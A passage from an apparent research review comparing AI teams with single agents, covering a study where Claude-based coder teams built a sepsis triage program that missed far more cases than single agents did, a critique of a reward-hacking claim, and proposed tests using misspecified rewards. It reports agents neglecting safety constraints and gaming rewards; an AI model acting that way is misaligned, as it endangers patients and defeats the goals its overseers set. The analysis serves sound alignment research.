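The studies above trained their agents for the comparison. Other work uses already trained language models and compares a single agent with a team of copies. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones. Transcripts suggested that agents working on narrow parts of a problem dropped the constraints that applied to the whole problem.

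Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause with five Claude models. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model as the single agent. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The stated safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

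No agent could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the lowest possible average cost at that catch rate was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to compromise, and the researchers used the single agent's compromise as the standard.

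With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A team's behaviour on this task poorly predicted its behaviour on a second one, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

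Coders here often kept to their own modules, did not test the complete program, and left alone any problem outside their assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and it is closer to the opposite of role drift.

The most reliable remedy tested loosened the division of labour. The project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

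The researchers used a regression to measure how much the diffusion of responsibility mattered on the sepsis task. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

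That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. The researchers gave a language model each run's final results before it labelled the behaviours from the transcripts. It had to support every positive label with a quotation, but the results may still have influenced its labelling. A general tendency towards caution could also have produced both the attempted fixes and the better scores. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

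The study compared systems with the same model and task, and ran most combinations about 30 times. It did not match the amount of computation, and it used no reward training, so there was no proxy reward for the agents to exploit. The agents knew both goals, and a team that caught fewer cases also saved money, which was its other goal. The results still raise doubts about the argument that confining each module to a role makes the system safer. A coder confined to its role can't quietly take over another agent's job, but it may also leave a visible fault for another agent to fix.

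### A claimed 34% reduction in reward hacking

Sahoo and Junkin (2025) report in *The Horcrux* that splitting tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduced the frequency of reward hacking by 34%. Their system has a planner, a coordinator and four executors, all built like GPT-2, a small language model. They trained it on 1,000 examples of human preferences between chatbot answers and tested it on 50.

Fifty examples are too few for this claim, especially when divided among four kinds of hacking. Sahoo and Junkin put the number in each category at roughly 0 to 25. If 10 of 25 examples in a category showed hacking, a 34% reduction would mean three or four fewer cases.

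The labels are also a weak measure of capture. The system labeled its internal pathways as hacking when average activations and detection scores exceeded thresholds that the researchers had chosen on validation data. On the test set, the average proxy reward was −0.009 and the average true reward was −0.005, both close to zero compared with their spread. These averages are no evidence that the system earned a high proxy reward at the expense of the true one.

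The 34% figure comes from comparing different depths of decomposition, and the comparison included no monolithic policy of the same size. Hacking also didn't fall steadily with depth, and was most frequent at about four to eight steps. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the link between depth and hacking is only a correlation and that a simple capacity bottleneck could explain the pattern. The system may have exploited its reward less only because it was less capable.

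### How close these studies come to a direct test

None of these studies trained modular and monolithic agents of matched size on a deliberately misspecified reward and then measured the true objective separately. The experiment on the planning system with an Actor, a Judge and an Editor did measure the true objective, but its shared and separate models differed in size.

Modest changes would bring some of the experiments much closer to testing which design better resists a misspecified reward. In the grid world, researchers could give the monolithic agent the sum of the modules' rewards and add one square where the reading for a single need always shows 5, whatever its real level. The agents would learn from the reading, and the researchers would score them on the real level. In the humanoid experiment, they could keep the reward that allows spurious reaches, change only the critic, and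 run several seeds.

The language-model workflows may be the easiest to adapt. Zeng and colleagues already compare them with a model trained alone that gets the same number of roles and calls. Repeating those runs with a training checker that accepts a known class of wrong answers, then scoring the results with an accurate checker, would show whether any workflow learns the exploit less often than the model trained alone.
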